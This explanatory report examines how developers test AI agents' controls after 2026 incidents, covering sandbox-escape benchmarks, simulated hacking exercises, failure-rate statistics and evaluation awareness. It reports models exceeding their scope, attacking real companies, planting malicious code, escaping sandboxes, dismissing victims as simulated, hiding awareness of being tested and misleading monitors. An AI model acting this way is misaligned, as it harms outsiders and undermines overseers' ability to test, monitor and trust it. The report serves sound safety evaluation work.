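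- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Its effect on internal agents would depend largely on which models the regulator could evaluate and block before release.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. That requirement alone would not cover a model the company never released.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Both measures could apply to an internal model that attacked an outside company.

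The SAFE AI Act comes closest to addressing the problem that the July attack exposed, because its evaluators could observe internal work, and liability would give developers a financial reason to stop a run they had doubts about. Most of its measures would not take effect until 18 months after it became law.

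## How can anyone tell whether the controls work?

A regulator with the power to block dangerous models would first have to identify them. Anthropic and OpenAI had tested their models before the 2026 incidents, but the results did not indicate what would happen.

Some controls are easy to check. For example, an office manager can log in with the agent's account, try to delete a customer record and see whether the database blocks the deletion. The result will be the same tomorrow unless someone changes the settings. An agent's behaviour is harder to check because it varies from one run to the next. Testers have to sample it, and the sample is only useful if it resembles the work the agent will do.

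### What the earlier tests left out

OpenAI warns that tests designed for short-running models can miss the failures of longer-running ones. In the Claude Opus 4.7 run that Anthropic studied most closely, the agent spent about 1,800 actions attacking its assigned target before it found the real company. A test that stopped after 500 actions would have shown an agent doing as it was told. Test length does not explain every miss, though, because Claude Mythos 5 had committed to publishing its malicious package by its 67th action.

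Before the incidents, Anthropic had never run a test hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within its scope. An agent has little reason to go out of scope if it can solve its task properly. If its surroundings are obviously artificial, testers learn nothing about how it acts when it is unsure whether they are real. Anthropic is now adding impossible tasks, runs of thousands of turns and groups of agents to its tests. A test with one agent could not have revealed that agents would share methods, which is what made the Hugging Face attack spread.

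Anthropic had also not been closely tracking biased reasoning. On a test it later built for this, Mythos 5 averaged about 4 out of 10 (lower is better) and Mythos Preview about 2.4. The two models had scored about the same on the general tests before release, so a more specific test might have caught the decline. However, the comparison is somewhat unfair to Mythos 5, because Anthropic built the new test from scenarios already known to provoke biased reasoning in Mythos 5 and other models.

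The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is adding checks that its tasks can be solved by the intended route. This makes sense for a test of hacking skill, but it removes tasks that can't be solved that way, which seem to provoke agents to overstep. Testers therefore also need deliberately impossible tasks, run in an environment the agent cannot leave.

### Rebuilding the incidents in simulation

Anthropic's standard testing before release now includes simulated versions of the summer's incidents. Another AI model, called an automated auditor, creates the agent's environment and tries to provoke bad behaviour.

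One scenario is a hacking exercise that can be solved only by going out of scope. Severely harmful actions in this scenario include faking an identity, planting malicious software, deceiving a person and breaking into an outsider's system. Another scenario is a coding task that an agent cannot finish inside its sandbox.

| Model | Severely harmful action in the hacking exercise | Attempted to cross the sandbox boundary in coding tasks |
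|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Mythos 5 did far worse than the other models in the hacking exercise. With 150 runs, the gap between Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 could easily be due to chance. Both improved on Mythos 5 but did worse than Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, so the results don't show a steady improvement. The older models may have been less willing to do harm, or less able to get that far in the exercise.

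A low score in the exercise also didn't guarantee good behaviour outside it. Opus 4.7 was among the better models at 22%, yet it had attacked a real company in four runs. The models also rank differently on the two tests. Mythos 5.1 never tried to cross the boundary in the coding tasks but did serious harm in a third of the hacking runs. However, when an outside partner tested Mythos 5.1, it exploited a weakness in its sandbox to read files outside it, an incident Anthropic rated as low severity.

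### What the simulated rates leave open

Because the auditor keeps trying to provoke the model, Anthropic expects these rates to be higher than a fixed environment would produce. It also doesn't know how often customers' agents meet an impossible task with unclear permission. The rate of harm in use depends on both:

rate in use = share of sessions with such a task × rate of harm in those sessions.

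The simulation estimates how often an agent does serious harm in such sessions, but not how common those sessions are. Suppose the agent does serious harm in 30% of them. A million sessions would then include about 30 harmful ones if one session in 10,000 is of this kind, and about 3,000 if one in 100 is.

AI models also grade the results, and an agent's reasoning could mislead them as it misled one of Anthropic's monitors. When run on the Mythos 5 incident, that monitor flagged about 1% of the agent's actions if it could read the agent's reasoning and about 50% if it could not. However, Anthropic had people review individual transcripts from the biased-reasoning test and found that the grader's scores seemed accurate.

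Whenever a model did severe harm in the hacking exercise, it had already concluded that something around it was fake, and this is the hardest result to interpret. Mythos 5 treated the whole environment as a simulation in 76% of its harmful runs, and in the other 24% it accepted that the computer systems were real but argued that the people were bots or actors. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 also called the environment simulated before doing harm, and all three models were right. Anthropic considers the behaviour less worrying if the environment contained signs that it was fake, such as messages from supposed people that read as though an AI had written them.

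Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence anyway. They recreated the UK institute's July exercise in simulation and found that Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for concluding that its targets were not real people. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly, though the problems were most pronounced in Mythos 5.

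Their recommendation seems right, because Mythos 5 said the same things about simulation while it was attacking real systems. If a model considers harm acceptable in a simulation, outsiders are safe only as long as the model can tell a simulation from the real world. The simulated rates are therefore good evidence that a model is willing to overstep, but they don't reliably predict how often it will.

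### Weakened sandboxes and Claude Mythos 5.2

Siren, a test Anthropic published in November 2026, is closer to ordinary work. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O’Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes giving models routine tasks in deliberately weakened sandboxes, with something outside the sandbox that would help them finish. According to a Chinese news report, *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026), the test covers more than 1,700 scenarios and 26 flawed sandboxes, which sit inside a stronger one that protects real systems. Some task descriptions add pressure such as urgency, but none instructs or permits the model to leave the sandbox.

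Siren distinguishes between a model reaching outside its sandbox, using what it finds there, and using it without reasonable grounds to think this is allowed. Anthropic calls the last of these misaligned use. It occurred in 25.8% of scenarios for Mythos 5, 12.7% for Mythos 5.1, and between 0.6% and 1.6% for Mythos 5.2 and the Claude 5.5 models.

Anthropic had already published results from a test with a weakened sandbox when it released Mythos 5.2 earlier that month. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 39% for Mythos 5. These rates are higher than Siren's rates of misaligned use, probably because they include cases where the model had some reason to think it had permission.

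The drop since Mythos 5 is much too large to be due to chance. Anthropic has not fully established the cause, though it thinks training on boundaries may have helped. But the newest models still reached outside, or tried to, in 21% to 32% of scenarios. Reaching outside matters even when a model takes nothing, because an office agent that opens the payroll folder, realises its mistake and closes the folder has still read everyone's salary.

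Anthropic also used Siren to test controls around the model. Anthropic added a system prompt describing the sandbox and its limits, with instructions to stop and report if the model lacked access. This reduced how often models reached outside the sandbox by 68% to 96%, depending on the model. When Anthropic combined the prompt with a tool for reporting weaknesses in the sandbox and with Claude Code's auto mode, misaligned use fell to 0% for five models and to 0.1% for Mythos 5.

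This is the most useful kind of result for a company choosing controls, because it covers several controls working together. But Anthropic also used Siren to tune auto mode, so auto mode may perform worse in situations that Siren leaves out. The models ran without the safeguards in customers' versions, which would tend to make the test harsher than real use.

Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour from Mythos 5.2 as low. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of the model's system card (the document a developer publishes about a model's abilities and risks), Mowshowitz (2026) tentatively agrees that the risk from misalignment is low. But he calls judgements about whether a model has crossed one of Anthropic's risk thresholds "a function of vibes". Test results can inform these judgements, but someone still has to decide what rate of misbehaviour is acceptable.

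### How much do 300 clean runs prove?

A result of 0% means only that nothing happened in the runs that someone tried. Suppose a developer tests an agent 300 times and sees no failures. If the agent's true failure rate is p, the chance of 300 clean runs in a row is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The highest rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01.

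An agent that fails in about 1% of runs would pass such a test about one time in 20. If customers ran a million sessions, up to about 10,000 could fail. The true number could be zero, because the calculation gives an upper limit, not an estimate.

If a test of n runs finds no failures, the 95% upper limit on the true failure rate is roughly 3/n. Five models had a 0% failure rate in about 1,700 Siren scenarios, so the limit for each is about 0.18%. A developer would need about three million runs without a failure to lower the limit to one in a million.

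Incidents like those of 2026 are so rare that most tests would miss them. In Anthropic's first search of its hacking tests, six of 141,006 runs involved an incident, or about one run in 23,500. At that rate, a test of 300 runs would have about a 1.3% chance of including one. A tester would need about 70,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

The arithmetic holds only if the runs are independent and resemble real use. A tester who runs ten scenarios 30 times each may learn a lot about those ten but little about any others. Scenarios designed to tempt the system make better use of a limited number of runs, because failures are more common in them, but the tester then has to guess how often such temptations occur in practice.

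### When the agent recognises the test

A test is also less like real use if the agent knows it is being tested. When UK AISI tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2, the model considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which checks whether a model behaves as its developer intends.

Suppose an agent would misbehave in 10% of real sessions but behaves well whenever it suspects a test. If it never suspected, a tester would expect about 30 failures in 300 runs and would almost certainly notice the problem. If it suspected a test in 96% of runs, only the other 4% could reveal anything, so the failure rate in testing would be

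0.04 × 0.10 = 0.004, or 0.4%.

The tester would then expect about one failure, with a 30% chance of seeing none. A test could therefore show no failures even if the failure rate were ten times the 1% limit.

This is close to a worst case. A model that suspects a test isn't necessarily sure of it, and may behave no differently. The 96% itself matters less than the difference between how often Mythos 5.2 suspects a test during testing and during use. If it suspected a test just as often during ordinary office work, its good behaviour would probably carry over. The institute's figure comes from testing alone, so it doesn't show whether the rate is different in use.

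Anthropic has looked for signs that a model's awareness of being tested affects what it does. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviewed each transcript from Anthropic's automated audit, and a judge scored the evidence. For Mythos 5.2, they linked this awareness to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of how those choices changed. Without that estimate, a reader cannot tell whether to adjust the other test results up or down.

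A model's awareness that it is being tested could change its behaviour in either direction. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reports that removing this awareness made models do covert harm more often, while adding it made them do so less often. In Anthropic's hacking exercise, models seemed more willing to do harm when they believed nothing was real. These findings are compatible, because a model has a reason to behave well if it expects someone to judge its conduct but an excuse not to if it thinks nobody can be hurt, and the same test could suggest either idea.

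Testers cannot rely on a model's output to show whether it has recognised a test. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed its awareness in only 2.3% of interactions. Newer models can also do more reasoning without writing it down. 凤凰网 reports that GPT-6 Astra, with no written working, solved maths problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, compared with about six minutes for the best model tested before it. Recognising a test probably takes far less reasoning than that. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

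XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the UK institute agree that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model tested, but disagree about whether newer models behave better because of improved training or because they recognise tests. The large drop in Siren is consistent with either explanation.

Researchers could test this by changing the model's internal activity to suppress its awareness of being tested, then rerunning the same scenarios. If misbehaviour stayed rare, better training would be the more likely explanation. Apollo Research (2026) argues that outside evaluators need access to models' internals for this work, since a deceptive model that recognised tests could appear harmless in all of them. Few outsiders have such access, even among the assessors now placed inside AI companies.

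### Replays and limited deployment

Developers can also fill some of the gaps in the evidence by replaying past failures with a new model or safeguard, or by giving an agent real work on a small scale while they watch it closely.

| Method | What it can establish | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Tests before release | How often an agent oversteps in situations that testers thought of | Unforeseen situations, very rare failures and changes in behaviour when the agent recognises a test |
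| Replays of past failures | Whether a new model or safeguard handles a known failure better | New kinds of failure, and how a new model would have acted from the start |
| Limited monitored deployment | How an agent behaves on real work with real instructions | Rare failures, failures that the monitor overlooks and work that the first users do not do |

Replays are quick and start from something that really happened, but a new model has to continue from decisions it might never have made. When Anthropic replayed the key decisions in its incidents with newer models, it mostly gave each model one turn, and it warns that this doesn't reliably show how the model would behave in a whole run.

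Limited deployment is the only one of these methods that can find a problem nobody thought to test for. OpenAI learned this way that its long-running model would get around a sandbox and a scanner, behaviour its existing tests had missed. OpenAI later built tests from those failures and found that improving the model's results on them led to safer behaviour in use. OpenAI gives no figures, but this is some evidence that tests based on real failures predict later behaviour.

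The drawback is that other people bear some of the risk while the developer learns. The model did little damage when it posted its result on GitHub, but an agent in a small deployment could also delete a customer's records. The method is therefore suitable only after tests have ruled out the more likely disasters, and only if someone can undo mistakes and stop the agent quickly.

How much a deployment with no detected failures shows about safety also depends on the monitor. If an agent completes n sessions with no detected failure, and the monitor catches a share d of failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is roughly 3/(n × d). For 10,000 sessions, that is 0.03% with a perfect monitor and 0.06% with one that catches half of all failures. A developer that doesn't know its monitor's miss rate can't calculate this limit, so it has to test the monitor too, for example by planting known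 failures and counting how many the monitor catches.

The office manager could stage her own deployment by letting the agent correct 100 of the 2,000 addresses, then checking each one by hand. If all 100 are right, the true error rate could still be about 3%, or up to about 56 wrong addresses among the remaining 1,900. That may be acceptable for a mailing list that she can restore from a backup. For final payment demands, she could check another 300 before letting the agent continue. She should also include some awkward cases in the first batch, such as a blank row or a customer whose record is locked, because she would learn little from 100 easy addresses about what the agent does when it gets stuck.
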